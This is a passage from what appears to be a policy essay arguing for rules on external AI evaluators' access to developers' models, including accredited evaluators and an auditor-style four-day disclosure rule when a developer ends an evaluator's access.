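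The worry that developers would do only the minimum is fair, but falling short of it seems to be the more common problem so far. Most of the testing periods that companies have disclosed were shorter than the EU's recommended minimum of 20 business days. Companies that did more than the law required would also still benefit in reputation, as they do now. A legal minimum would matter most for developers that offer outsiders almost nothing, and those developers are the least likely to be influenced by Anthropic's example.

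A stronger objection is that the science is immature, but this applies to laws that prescribe particular tests. A law could instead leave the choice of tests to evaluators and regulate their relationship with developers. It could require each large developer to appoint an accredited evaluator for two years, pay into a common fund and give written reasons for refusing any request. These rules would still apply if someone invented a better test for deception.

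Supporters of compulsory access tend to overlook that governments have interests too. A White House hold has already put AISI's early access to American models in doubt, and an export-control order shut off two of Anthropic's models. Government-appointed evaluators might hesitate to publish findings that embarrassed the government, and a law that gave one country's institute exclusive access could shut out more experienced testers elsewhere. Having accredited private evaluators work alongside government ones would reduce these risks.

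Congress could also adopt a small rule from finance while it debates larger ones. When a listed American company dismisses its financial auditor, it must tell investors within four business days and describe any recent disagreements with the auditor. If the same rule applied to AI evaluators, Anthropic could still end METR's access at any time, but it would have to publicly disclose the decision and any recent disagreements with METR within four business days.
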